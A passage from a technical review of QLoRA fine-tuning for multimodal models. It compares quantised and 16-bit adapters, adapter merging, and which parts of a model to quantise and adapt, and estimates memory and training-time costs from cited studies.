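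| Test | Model | 16-bit LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam, commonsense | phi-1.5, 1.4 billion | 74.8 | 74.7 |
| Islam, commonsense | Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 84.0 | 83.3 |
| Islam, commonsense | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 89.0 | 88.8 |
| *QeRL*, maths | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| *QeRL*, maths | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 88.1 | 85.0 |
| Nina and colleagues, Portuguese | BERTimbau, 110 million | 78.0 | 73.2 |
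| Nina and colleagues, Portuguese | BERTimbau, 335 million | 81.3 | 80.0 |

The *QeRL* experiment also measured the models before training, when rounding to NF4 had lowered the smaller model's score by 3.7 points and the larger one's by 5.8. Training therefore recovered all of the first loss and about half of the second. *QeRL* argues that rounding noise can help reinforcement learning, because it flattens the model's output probabilities and leads it to try more varied answers. The results support this for NVFP4, a newer 4-bit format that beat 16-bit LoRA at both sizes, but not for NF4.

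The learning rate seems to matter more with 4-bit weights. When Nina and colleagues lowered it almost fivefold, the gap between the two methods grew from 5 to 18 points on the smaller encoder and from 1 to 7 on the larger. Their adapters covered only the attention matrices, so they may have been less able to compensate for rounding elsewhere. *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that QLoRA needed a higher learning rate, and attributes this to quantisation noise. Noise may be only part of the reason, since 16-bit adapters also need higher rates than full fine-tuning.

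None of these comparisons used images, so for multimodal models parity with 16-bit LoRA is an extrapolation from text.

### An adapter that repairs rounding errors

A QLoRA adapter starts with B at zero, as in ordinary LoRA, but quantisation has already changed the base weights from W to Ŵ. Suppose the four weights in the miniature block form one row of a matrix, and the input is (1, 1, 1, 1). The original weights give an output of 0.170 and the restored weights give 0.160. If the training target is 0.170, the adapter will learn to add 0.010, even though the original weights already gave the correct output.

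Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LoftQ*, give the adapter a head start on this repair. Before training, they look for a quantised matrix Q and an adapter BA that together come as close as possible to the original weights, by minimising

‖W − Q − BA‖

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. LoftQ starts with an adapter of zero and alternates between two steps. It quantises W − BA to get Q, then finds the rank-r matrix closest to the remaining error W − Q and makes that the new adapter. The second step uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-1 pieces in order of size. LoftQ keeps the r largest pieces. It needs no training data, and a developer can reuse the result for different tasks.

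At 4 bits, LoftQ's benefit over QLoRA is modest and inconsistent. On the text model LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles gave a perplexity of 5.08 with 16-bit LoRA, 5.70 with QLoRA and 5.24 with LoftQ. But on GSM8K, QLoRA and LoftQ scored almost the same, at 35.1% and 35.0%. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 39.9% with QLoRA, 45.0% with LoftQ and 43.1% with 16-bit LoRA. Li, Yu and colleagues suspect that the 16-bit run overfitted, since adding regularisation raised its score to 45.3%. At 2 bits, QLoRA failed to train at all, while LoftQ reached 20.9% on the 7-billion-parameter model. More recently, Islam found LoftQ and QLoRA nearly tied at 4 bits, with 74.8% and 74.7% on phi-1.5.

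A rough calculation suggests why the head start is small. If the rounding errors in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix were random and independent, each of the strongest directions would hold about 4/4,096 of the total squared error, so a rank-16 adapter could remove less than 2% of it. Training can do better because the adapter only needs to correct the outputs for inputs that occur in practice, and those tend to lie in far fewer directions. *CLoQ* (2025) uses sample data to choose the starting adapter, and reports better arithmetic scores than QLoRA on Llama-2-7B at 4 bits. Another variant, QPiSSA, moves a matrix's strongest directions into the adapter before rounding the rest. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), its advantage depends on the matrix having a few dominant directions.

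These schemes also make it harder to recover the base model by switching off the adapter. With LoftQ, switching it off removes the initial correction for quantisation error along with the changes made in training. After more than one round of LoftQ, the remaining matrix also differs from the ordinary quantised one, because later rounds quantise W minus the adapter. That matrix would be a poor baseline for measuring what fine-tuning changed.

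### Merging after training

The safest way to run a QLoRA model is to keep the adapter separate, on the same 4-bit weights it trained with. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko do this so that the frozen weights are identical in training and use. But a separate adapter adds computation to every layer. *EpiLoRA* (2026) reports that one rank-64 adapter increased the latency of the text model Qwen3-8B by 16% with a 16-bit base and by 43% with an NVFP4 base, when serving a single request with standard software. Merging the adapter into the base weights removes this extra latency.

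A developer can merge the adapter into either the restored 16-bit weights, Ŵ, or the original ones, W. Merging into Ŵ reproduces the trained model almost exactly, but the result takes up as much space as a 16-bit model. W has no rounding errors, but the adapter never trained with it. In the example above, the adapter learned to add 0.010 to make up for rounding. The original weights already gave the right answer, 0.170, so adding the adapter to them would give 0.180. Whether merging into W makes the model better or worse overall depends on how much of the adapter corrects for rounding.

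Rounding the merged weights back to 4 bits is riskier. The restored weights already equal permitted values, so rounding erases any update smaller than half the distance to the next one. For instance, if training raised the third weight in the block from 0.0492 to 0.0542, rounding would return it to 0.0492. The weight would have to rise by more than 0.009 to reach the next permitted value. Merging can also change weights that the adapter left alone. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* notes that Hugging Face's adapter library recalculates the scales when it merges into 4-bit weights. If the largest weight in the block grew from 0.20 to 0.21, the new scale would shift the third weight from 0.0492 to 0.0517.

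*Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much merging an adapter and rounding the result reduces accuracy, by fine-tuning text models that their publishers had released in 4-bit formats. One of them, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, classified bank customers' requests with 93.0% accuracy while the adapter was separate and 55.6% after merging and rounding. Rounding methods designed to preserve the merged weights more closely tended to erase more of the training, because the permitted weights closest to the merged ones are usually those of the base model. These models used NVFP4 and a related format, so the size of the loss may not carry over to NF4. A developer who tested such a merged model only on old tasks could easily conclude that it had forgotten very little, and miss that it had lost much of what it learned in fine-tuning.

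Several methods avoid the problem by preparing for the merge during training. *QA-LoRA* (2023) makes the adapter change all the weights in a group by the same amount. It can then fold the change into the group's zero-point, an offset that some integer formats store next to the scale but NF4 lacks. *Scale-QLoRA* freezes the 4-bit codes and trains only the scales, rounding them to permitted values on every forward pass, so merging changes nothing.

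Another approach rounds the sum of base and adapter weights on every forward pass and ignores the rounding when calculating gradients. In tests by Li, Wang and colleagues, this reduced the accuracy lost in merging to at most 0.2 points, but each training step on the Llama model took 3.9 times as long as with *Scale-QLoRA*. The approach also works only if the merging software rounds by the same rule as the training software. When the two used slightly different versions of rounding to the nearest value, accuracy fell by about a point, and a deliberately mismatched rule lowered it to roughly zero.

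## Which parts of a multimodal model to quantise and adapt

A developer who applies QLoRA to a multimodal model must decide, for each part, whether to store its weights in 4 bits and whether to attach adapters to it. Many leave both choices to the software. Most QLoRA training uses bitsandbytes, a library that stores weights in 4 bits. Its standard setting converts all linear layers (layers that multiply their input by a weight matrix), as Daniel and Michael explain in *Dynamic 4-bit Quantization* (2024), so it quantises the vision encoder and projector as well as the language decoder. By contrast, researchers who apply text-model quantisation methods to multimodal models typically quantise only the decoder, as Das, La and colleagues note in *Towards Understanding Best Practices for Quantization of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

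PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, adapts only the query and value matrices by default, according to the *PEFT documentation*. For QLoRA, Hugging Face's *Quantization* guide recommends the "all-linear" setting, which adapts every linear layer. In a multimodal model, that can include layers in the encoder and projector. Unsloth, another popular library, adapts both vision and language layers by default and lets users turn off either, according to its *Vision Fine-tuning* guide.

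A developer who copies a published LoRA recipe may be fully training two very large matrices as well as the adapters. The example in Unsloth's guide trains full copies of the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output matrix, which scores the next token. So does a configuration from a Hugging Face multimodal guide, quoted in the forum thread *Creating language model only Lora Config*. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, each matrix has 614 million weights, more than ten times as many as a set of rank-16 adapters for the whole decoder of Qwen3-VL-8B.

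### The vision encoder

Quantising the vision encoder usually saves little memory. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the encoder has about 0.3 billion weights, or 4.3% of the total. Quantising them to NF4 reduces their size from 0.6 GB at 16 bits to 0.15 GB, while quantising the decoder saves almost 10 GB.

The loss of accuracy at 4 bits depends on the method. Two studies tested CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder but no decoder. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the label whose vector is closest to the picture's. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (Kim, Yeom and colleagues, 2025) rounded the image encoder's weights with AWQ, a method that uses sample data to protect the most important weights. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell from 68.3% to 66.7%.

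*LQA* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) quantises CLIP with bitsandbytes, which needs no sample data, and adjusts the model's predictions as it processes more images. Average accuracy over seven image datasets was 65.6% without quantisation, 61.5% with the image encoder in 4 bits and 64.3% with the text encoder in 4 bits. The gap between the encoders was much larger at 2 bits. With a different rounding method, accuracy was 46.9% with the image encoder in 2 bits and 61.3% with the text encoder in 2 bits.

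The damage can be more obvious in a model that writes sentences. Daniel and Michael, who develop Unsloth, compared descriptions of one picture per model.

| Model | All linear layers in 4 bits | Most sensitive layers left in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion | 1.36 GB; describes a train as a coastal scene | 1.81 GB; describes the train |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11 billion | 6.54 GB; accurate, but drops a remark about the picture's purpose | 7.23 GB; the remark returns |
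| Pixtral, 12 billion | 7.83 GB; describes a dental X-ray but not what its arrows are for | 8.42 GB; begins to interpret the arrows |

One picture per model is weak evidence, and the missing remark about the Llama picture was minor. But the Qwen2-VL failure is serious, and a developer could avoid it by using less than half a gigabyte more. The sensitive layers differed between models. For Pixtral, Daniel and Michael recommend leaving the whole encoder unquantised, and they needed an extra 3.5 GB to match the 16-bit description fully. In Llama 3.2 Vision, the cross-attention layers, which bring image information into the decoder, caused more trouble than the encoder.

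An adapter on the encoder can learn to correct some of the encoder's rounding errors and to handle unfamiliar kinds of picture. Training it requires passing gradients back through the decoder and projector, and storing or recomputing the encoder's activations. The adapter can also change how the encoder represents every other picture. If a developer quantises the encoder without adapting it, only the later parts can compensate, and they cannot recover details missing from the encoder's output.

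### Rounding activations as well as weights

QLoRA rounds only weights. Some software for running finished models also rounds activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, because low-precision arithmetic is faster. This is attractive for vision encoders, which process all the patches of an image at once and are often limited by arithmetic speed. But rounding activations as well makes it much harder to preserve accuracy. When Kim and colleagues used simple rounding to 8 bits for both weights and activations, CLIP's accuracy fell from 68.3% to 34.0%, and at 4 bits it fell to 0.1%.

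The cause is a small number of very large activations. In these tests, all the activations entering a layer share one scale, so the largest determines the spacing between the values they can be rounded to. In the layer of CLIP most sensitive to rounding, the largest activation averages about 41. If 8-bit codes cover the range from −41 to 41, neighbouring values are about 0.33 apart, and any activation between −0.16 and 0.16 becomes zero.

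The very large activations mostly occur at patches of uninformative background and first appear in the encoder's middle layers. In text models they appear in early layers, often at special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text. Kim and colleagues suggest that an encoder needs several layers to identify uninformative patches. When they blacked out the backgrounds of some photographs, making these patches easier to identify, the large activations appeared in earlier layers, which supports their explanation.

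These activations are also very similar across images, so Kim and colleagues' method, RegCache, collects examples in advance, averages them and inserts the result into the encoder's attention layers as extra entries. It then deletes the patches that still produce the largest activations. RegCache raised CLIP's accuracy at 8 bits from 34.0% to 59.7% without any training. More elaborate rounding methods also work well at 8 bits, and one reached 67.4% on its own and 68.1% with RegCache.

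At 4 bits, the problem remains serious in complete multimodal models. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 59.0% of questions correctly on GQA, a test of reasoning about images. With simple 4-bit quantisation of its encoder, it answered 22.3% correctly, and the best combination with RegCache raised this to 44.0%. These scores can't be used to predict how a QLoRA encoder would perform, because QLoRA does not quantise activations.

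### The projector

The projector is so small that its precision hardly affects memory use. The projector in LLaVA-1.5-7B has about 21 million weights, which take up 42 MB at 16 bits and 11 MB in NF4.

The projector also tolerates rounding well. *Bi-VLM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the projectors of three multimodal models to about 1 bit per weight and left everything else at full precision. Accuracy on the picture questions in ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test of school science, changed by less than half a point in every model. The largest relative loss on any of the paper's tests was about 6%. But a robust projector cannot make up for damage elsewhere. When Daniel and Michael left the linear projections of Qwen2-VL-2B in 16 bits and quantised the rest, the model still described the train as a coastal scene.

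BLIP-2, an older multimodal model, uses a small transformer called a Q-Former instead of a simple projector. Das and colleagues found that the Q-Former's precision mattered little when BLIP-2 answered questions or wrote captions, but considerably more when they used the model without its decoder to match images with texts.

With "all-linear", the projector also gets an adapter. Some developers prefer to train all its weights, as Zhai and colleagues did with LLaVA. The projector cannot then be stored in 4 bits, because QLoRA cannot update 4-bit weights directly. Keeping it in 16 bits takes little extra memory, so it seems sensible in either case.

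### The language decoder

Nearly all of QLoRA's memory saving comes from quantising the decoder, so there is little reason to use QLoRA if the decoder stays in 16 bits. A typical QLoRA setup attaches adapters to all seven matrices in each decoder layer, whereas PEFT's default would adapt only two.

Das and colleagues measured how far they could quantise BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5-7B without fine-tuning them. They used AWQ and GPTQ to vary the precision of the encoder, the decoder and BLIP-2's Q-Former between 2 and 8 bits. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the rounding errors. Both methods used 128 image-text pairs from each task for calibration. With either method, the models came close to their original performance at an average of 3.5 to 4.5 bits per weight. Simple rounding to evenly spaced values, with one scale for a whole matrix, needed 6 to 8 bits for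 matching images with texts and 8 to 10 for captioning.

NF4 is more refined than simple rounding but, unlike AWQ and GPTQ, uses no sample data. Its 4.1 bits per weight are within the range that worked for those two methods, which is encouraging but not a test of NF4 itself.

When Das and colleagues lowered the decoder's precision, question-answering accuracy usually fell sooner than when they lowered the encoder's. Keeping the encoder at a higher precision did not help if the decoder's was too low. In some configurations, BLIP-2 lost all its question-answering ability even though its weights averaged about 7 bits, because the decoder's weights were rounded very coarsely. Quantising both parts was worse than quantising either alone.

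Images may also make the decoder harder to quantise. *Advancing Multimodal Large Language Models with Quantization-Aware Scale Learning for Efficient Adaptation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports more very large activations in one block of LLaVA-13B's decoder when the input includes an image. QLoRA does not round these activations, but they multiply the rounding errors in the weights. In the four-weight example from the section on QLoRA, the second weight had an error of −0.005, which produces an output error of −0.005 when the input is 1 and −0.25 when it is 50. NF4's permitted values do not take into account which weights will be multiplied by large inputs.

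### How bit width and method affect the comparison

Das and colleagues also estimated each part's importance by training a statistical model to predict a multimodal model's score from the bit widths of its parts, then measuring how much the prediction depended on each part's bit width. The table gives the encoder's share of the total importance. The decoder accounts for nearly all the rest.

| Model and task | Encoder's share with GPTQ | Encoder's share with AWQ |
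|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, GQA | 20.9% | 5.4% |
| LLaVA, VQAv2 (questions about photographs) | 27.9% | 6.1% |
| BLIP-2, VQAv2 | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| BLIP-2, captions | 50.4% | 17.1% |

With GPTQ, LLaVA's encoder has 20–30% of the importance but only 4.3% of the weights, so it is much more sensitive to quantisation per weight than the decoder. This is a reason to leave the encoder in 16 bits, which raises LLaVA's average from 4.1 to about 4.6 bits per weight.

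The shares summarise all the configurations tested, including some at 2 and 3 bits, where performance can collapse, so they do not measure how much accuracy a 4-bit encoder loses. A part's share also depends on how much accuracy is lost by quantising the other parts. On captions and question answering, AWQ lost accuracy faster than GPTQ at very low precision. If most of that loss came from the decoder, the encoder's share would shrink even if the encoder were no more robust.

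Wang, Huang and colleagues worked at much lower precision, between 1 and 1.1 bits per weight, and described vision encoders as highly sensitive to quantisation. If weights follow a normal distribution, rounding each one to the best two values (1 bit) leaves a squared error equal to 36% of the weights' total squared size, while a good set of 16 values (4 bits) leaves about 1%. 1-bit methods reduce this error by sorting weights into groups with different scales and giving a few weights a second bit, but the error is still far larger than at 4 bits.

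Even at 1 bit, rounding the decoder did more damage than rounding the encoder in 12 of the 15 comparisons that Wang, Huang and colleagues made (three models on five measures). Almost all the scores match those listed elsewhere in the paper for BiLLM, an earlier 1-bit method, so the comparisons seem to have used it. The next table shows accuracy on ScienceQA's picture questions with BiLLM and with Bi-VLM, the team's own method.

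| Part quantised, and method | Llama 3.2 Vision, 11 billion | LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
| Encoder, BiLLM | 71.4% | 83.0% | 71.4% |
| Decoder, BiLLM | 13.0% | 72.8% | 62.6% |
| Decoder, Bi-VLM | 58.8% | 93.6% | 68.3% |
| Whole model, Bi-VLM | 58.4% | 83.4% | 64.0% |

With BiLLM, the decoder was the weaker part of all three models. Llama's score of 13.0% is lower than random guessing would give, so it had probably stopped giving valid answers to most questions. With Bi-VLM, the weaker part depended on the model. Quantising LLaVA-OneVision's decoder lowered its score by only 2.3 points, and quantising the rest of the model lowered it by another 10.1. The encoder probably caused most of that second drop, since projectors made little difference in the other tests. In Llama, the decoder still accounted for almost all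 of the loss.

Both studies find the decoder more sensitive than the encoder in most tests, but the encoder is highly sensitive for its size, to a degree that varies with the method. The 1-bit results are a poor guide to QLoRA because rounding errors are much smaller at 4 bits. The most relevant evidence here for NF4 comes from the Unsloth examples and the CLIP experiment with bitsandbytes, which suggest testing the encoder in each model before quantising it.

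### Training scales instead of adapters

Xie and colleagues designed QSLAW for fine-tuning multimodal models with quantised decoders. It replaces LoRA's thin matrices with trainable scales, one for each group of, for example, 128 weights. Before rounding, it divides each weight w by its group's scale s:

ŵ = Δ · (clamp(round(w / (s·Δ)) + z, 0, 15) − z)

Here Δ is the distance between permitted values, z is an offset, and clamp keeps the 4-bit code between 0 and 15. Changing s shifts the whole group relative to the permitted values. Training can therefore adjust s so that rounding harms the model's answers as little as possible, especially where a weight is multiplied by a large activation. For LLaVA-13B, QSLAW trains 84 million parameters, compared with 501 million in the QLoRA adapter that Xie and colleagues used.

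When Xie and colleagues trained the scales on the image-text task alone, the training loss fell quickly but accuracy was mediocre. They interpret this as overfitting that harmed the decoder's language ability, so they added passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in equal proportion to the task data. Because mixing in the text from the start seemed to slow the model's adaptation to images, the final method warms up on image-text data only and adds the WikiText passages later.

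The QSLAW experiments tested each step on ScienceQA with LaVIN-7B, a multimodal model trained with small adapters, which scores 89.41% at full precision. The last column uses LoRA with OmniQuant as the baseline. OmniQuant is a 4-bit quantisation method with evenly spaced values, and QSLAW also starts from it.

| Training of the 4-bit decoder | Accuracy | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OmniQuant, LoRA | 88.38% | baseline |
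| OmniQuant, scales, image-text task only | 84.65% | −3.73 |
| OmniQuant, scales, mixed with text from the start | 88.68% | +0.30 |
| OmniQuant, scales, warm-up and then mixed | 89.79% | +1.41 |
| NF4, LoRA (QLoRA) | 88.27% | −0.11 |
| NF4, scales, warm-up and then mixed | 88.98% | +0.60 |

The scales alone scored 3.62 points below QLoRA, while the complete QSLAW method scored 1.52 points above it. About half of that gain came from replacing NF4, since QSLAW with NF4 beat QLoRA by 0.71 points. The choice of training data made a larger difference than either the number format or the switch from adapters to scales.

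Training on the task alone could plausibly have damaged the decoder's language ability, but this explanation has not been well tested. Scores fell by 5.2 points on questions with an image and by 2.9 on questions with no context, whereas damage confined to language might affect both about equally. A separate language test before and after training would give a clearer answer.

On LLaVA-13B, QLoRA scored 86.96%, compared with 90.92% for full fine-tuning and 91.04% for QSLAW. Xie and colleagues attribute QLoRA's lower score to how NF4 handles large activations. But QLoRA scored only 74.04% with a lower adapter rank, so the adapter settings had a large effect, and there was no 16-bit LoRA run to separate the effect of quantisation from that of LoRA. The gap was much smaller on LaVIN-7B, where QLoRA was 1.1 points behind a full-precision model that also used adapters (though not LoRA).

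### Selecting matrices by name

A developer can give PEFT a list of matrix names, such as q_proj for the query matrix, instead of "all-linear". PEFT then adapts every matrix whose full name ends in one of those names. This works well in a text model, but the vision encoder in a multimodal model is also a transformer and often uses the same names. A list meant for the decoder can therefore also select matrices in the vision encoder.

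This happened in the Janus-Pro-7B experiments by Colasurdo and colleagues. Their list of seven names matched 282 matrices, 210 in the decoder and 72 in the encoder that the model uses to understand images. They trained either on text or on generating images from captions, and neither task uses that encoder. Its adapters therefore received no gradient, and all 72 B matrices were still at their starting value of zero after training.

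The mistake therefore did not harm the model, but it increased the number of adapted matrices by a third, and anyone reading the configuration would think that training had changed the encoder. If the training data had included questions about pictures, the same list could have caused the encoder's adapters to train, so a study meant to test changes to the decoder alone would have changed the encoder too.

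Selecting layers too broadly can also crash training, which at least alerts the developer to the problem. The Hugging Face forum thread *Peft 0.18.1 crashing when fine-tuning* describes this happening with Gemma 4, Google's family of multimodal models, when the selection included a type of layer in the image and audio encoders that PEFT did not support.

A developer can restrict adapters to the decoder by giving PEFT a pattern that includes the decoder's part of the full module name, or by turning off the vision layers in Unsloth. The developer can also print the names of the adapted matrices before training to find unwanted matches, and check the B matrices afterwards to find adapters that never trained.

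## Memory, time and accuracy compared with full fine-tuning

The memory a training run needs depends largely on which parts of the model are quantised and adapted. In 2023, Dettmers and colleagues reported that QLoRA reduced the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter text model from more than 780 GB with full fine-tuning to less than 48 GB, which fits on a single professional GPU. Savings tend to be smaller on multimodal models, because images use memory that 4-bit weights do not reduce.

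### Weights, gradients and optimiser state

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) calculates the memory needed to fully fine-tune a text model. Full fine-tuning with Adam stores four numbers for every weight: the weight, its gradient and Adam's two running averages. At 32 bits each, they take 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters. Training mostly in 16-bit arithmetic usually needs as much memory, because the software keeps an extra 32-bit copy of each weight.

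LoRA needs no gradients or averages for the frozen weights, so they take up only 2 bytes each, or 16 GB. Adapter weights still take 16 bytes each, but rank-16 adapters on all seven matrices in each decoder layer of Qwen3-VL-8B have only about 44 million weights, which take up 0.7 GB. QLoRA stores the frozen weights at 4.127 bits each, including the doubly quantised scales, so they take up 4.1 GB.

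The table adds a frozen vision encoder of 0.4 billion weights, left in 16 bits. All figures are in GB.

| | Full fine-tuning | 16-bit LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder weights | 32 | 16 | 4.1 |
| Decoder gradients | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Adam's averages for the decoder | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Adapter, with its gradients and averages | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Vision encoder | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total before activations | 128.8 | 17.5 | 5.6 |

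In practice, QLoRA usually needs somewhat more memory than this. Software often leaves the embedding table and the output matrix in 16 bits, which adds about 1.8 GB for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. A high rank can add much more. At rank 256, the adapter and its training state would need 11 GB, more than twice as much as the 4-bit decoder. Lowering a rank that is already small saves little memory. In *BQ-LoRA* (2026), a QLoRA run on the text model Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 14.26 GB, of which Adam's averages accounted for only 77 MB.

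Dettmers and colleagues give a figure of 780 GB for full fine-tuning, which is 12 bytes per weight. At 16 bytes per weight, the same model would need 1,040 GB.

Full fine-tuning is more practical on several GPUs, because each one can store only part of the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages. Biderman and colleagues calculate that full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs needs 14 GB on each, slightly less than the 15.1 GB that LoRA needs on one. For a 70-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning would still need 140 GB per GPU, too much for the 80 GB cards they used, while LoRA would need 18.9 GB per GPU.

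### Activations and images

The totals above leave out activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, many of which the backward pass needs to calculate gradients. The gradient for an adapter's A matrix depends on the layer's input, and steps such as SiLU and softmax need stored values even where all the weights are frozen. LoRA therefore keeps nearly as many activations as full fine-tuning. QLoRA doesn't reduce this memory further, because it computes activations in 16 bits.

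By a rough count, training Qwen3-VL-8B stores 76,000 activations per token in each decoder layer. At 2 bytes per activation, the 36 layers take about 5.5 MB per token. Gradient checkpointing stores only the 4,096 activations per token that enter each layer, which reduces the total to 0.3 MB per token, plus temporary space for the layer being recalculated.

Each image adds hundreds or thousands of tokens. In Qwen3-VL, each image token covers 32 × 32 pixels, so a 1,024 × 1,024 image becomes 1,024 tokens. Without checkpointing, the decoder activations for this image take up 5.6 GB, more than the entire 4-bit decoder. With checkpointing, they take up 0.3 GB. Doubling the image's height and width quadruples these figures to 22 GB and 1.2 GB, and a batch of eight images at the larger size needs eight times as much. Developers can limit the resolution to save memory, but the model may then be unable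 to read small print or see fine detail.

If the encoder is frozen and has no adapters, the software can discard the encoder's activations as soon as it has computed the image vectors. If the encoder has adapters, the software has to keep or recalculate those activations, and Qwen3-VL's encoder processes four patches for every image token it passes to the decoder.

The scores for the next token also take up memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000, the scores for one position need 0.6 MB at 32 bits, twice as much as that position's checkpointed activations. Islam found that vocabulary size explained most of a 3.8 GiB difference in non-weight memory between two text models, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini. Training software can save some of this memory by not computing scores at image positions, since the model is not trained to predict image tokens.

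### Measured memory

In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) measured full fine-tuning and LoRA on Qwen3-VL-8B, adding up the memory of all the GPUs in each run. In *EMLoC*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA with QLoRA on two large models from InternVL2.5, an open multimodal family. The last row of the table shows Islam's results for a text model.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | 16-bit LoRA | QLoRA |
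|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion, image questions | 168.1 GB | 88.1 GB | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion, video questions | 113.1 GB | 56.9 GB | not tested |
| InternVL2.5, 26 billion | not tested | 72.9 GB | 38.1 GB |
| InternVL2.5, 38 billion | not tested | 94.8 GB | 43.4 GB |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, text only | not tested | 19.1 GiB | 10.0 GiB |

LoRA needed about half as much memory as full fine-tuning, and QLoRA needed about half as much as LoRA. The calculation, which excludes activations, predicted that LoRA would need only about a seventh as much as full fine-tuning, and QLoRA about a third as much as LoRA. Full fine-tuning in the video run also needed less than 128 GB, so the run probably stored some of the training state at lower precision than the calculation assumes.

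QLoRA might therefore need about a quarter of the memory of full fine-tuning, but this estimate combines results from different models and workloads. The saving is largest when the weights take up most of the memory, as with a large model, short sequences and a small batch. When Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, LoRA saved about 40% of peak memory compared with full fine-tuning at small batch sizes but only about 15% at large ones.

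The results for smaller models are closer to the calculation. Lin and colleagues needed 22.3 GB to train a LoRA adapter on the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 with sequences of 2,048 tokens, compared with 16.1 GB to run the model. Training therefore took nearly all the memory of a 24 GB consumer card. *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026) reports that 16-bit adapters on Qwen2.5-7B needed about 16 GiB with two sequences of 384 tokens, but ran out of memory on a 20 GB card at 2,048 tokens, even with checkpointing. Four LLaVA-1.5 images would exceed that length. The QLoRA run in *BQ-LoRA* needed 14.26 GB for the same base model with four sequences of 1,024 tokens, so it would probably have fitted on the 20 GB card.

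Reducing the number of image tokens can save more memory than quantising the weights. *Focusing on What Matters* (2025) describes a version of OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns images and instructions into robot actions, that uses fewer tokens per image. This reduced the average memory for LoRA training from 68.0 to 40.7 GiB per GPU at the same batch size. Storing the base weights in 4 bits would have saved about 10 GiB.

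Kowsher and Chen stored activations only for the last few hundred positions in each sequence. The earlier positions still take part in the forward pass, but gradients do not flow through them. With 300 positions, LoRA's memory use on image questions fell from 88.1 GB to 77.9 GB, and its average accuracy rose slightly, from 66.9% to 67.6%. On video questions, LoRA's accuracy fell at every setting they tried.

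### Training time

LoRA needs about two thirds as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab derives this by counting the multiplications for one token and one N × N weight matrix:

| Step | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the layer's output | N² | N² |
| Pass the gradient to the previous layer | N² | N² |
| Compute the gradient for the weights | N² | 0 |
| Run and train the adapter | 0 | 6Nr |
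| Total | 3N² | 2N² + 6Nr |

For a width of 4,096, LoRA needs 67.5% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256. Gradient checkpointing repeats the forward pass, which adds another N² to both columns and raises LoRA's share to about three quarters. The count leaves out the comparison of queries with keys, which takes the same amount of computation under both methods and makes up more of the total as images make sequences longer.

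LoRA can train more slowly than full fine-tuning, even though it does less arithmetic. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA processed about 15% fewer tokens per second than full fine-tuning at the same batch size, using eight H100 GPUs and Hugging Face's standard adapter library. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, timed small text models on an A100 GPU. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the forward and backward passes of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-xl took 437 milliseconds with LoRA and 343 with full fine-tuning. For the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, the times were 229 and 205. These timings exclude Adam's update, which takes longer when every weight is trained.

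*LoRAFusion* (2025) reports that an adapter reduces the speed of a frozen linear layer by about 40% on the forward pass and 36% on the backward pass. The adapter's multiplications are small, but the GPU has to read the layer's input again and add the adapter's result to the layer's output. Most of the extra time is spent moving data. Rank 32 was hardly slower than rank 16.

Those slowdowns cancel out LoRA's speed advantage. If each N² step takes one unit of time, a fully trained layer takes three units and a frozen layer takes two. Adding the adapter raises the frozen layer's time to 1/0.60 + 1/0.64 ≈ 3.2 units. Software that combines the adapter's operations with those of the frozen layer can avoid some of this slowdown.

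LoRA can still be faster on several GPUs. In *Focusing on What Matters*, the modified OpenVLA processed 353 examples per second with LoRA and 269 with full fine-tuning, at the same batch size on eight H100s. One likely reason is that full fine-tuning split the model across the GPUs, which then had to exchange weights and gradients. On Qwen3-VL-8B, Kowsher and Chen's image run took 11.0 minutes with LoRA and 13.3 with full fine-tuning, and their video run took 23.2 and 24.5 minutes. Their LoRA and full fine-tuning runs used different numbers of GPUs, so these times do not compare the methods' speed fairly.

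QLoRA is slower than 16-bit LoRA because it has to restore the 4-bit weights twice per training step, or three times with checkpointing. Islam found that 16-bit LoRA was 17% to 42% faster on five text models, including 22% on Qwen2.5-7B. In other studies that Islam cites, QLoRA ran at 0.7 to 0.8 times LoRA's speed. Restoring a matrix takes the same time however many tokens pass through it, so the relative slowdown should be smaller for long image sequences than for Islam's short commonsense questions.

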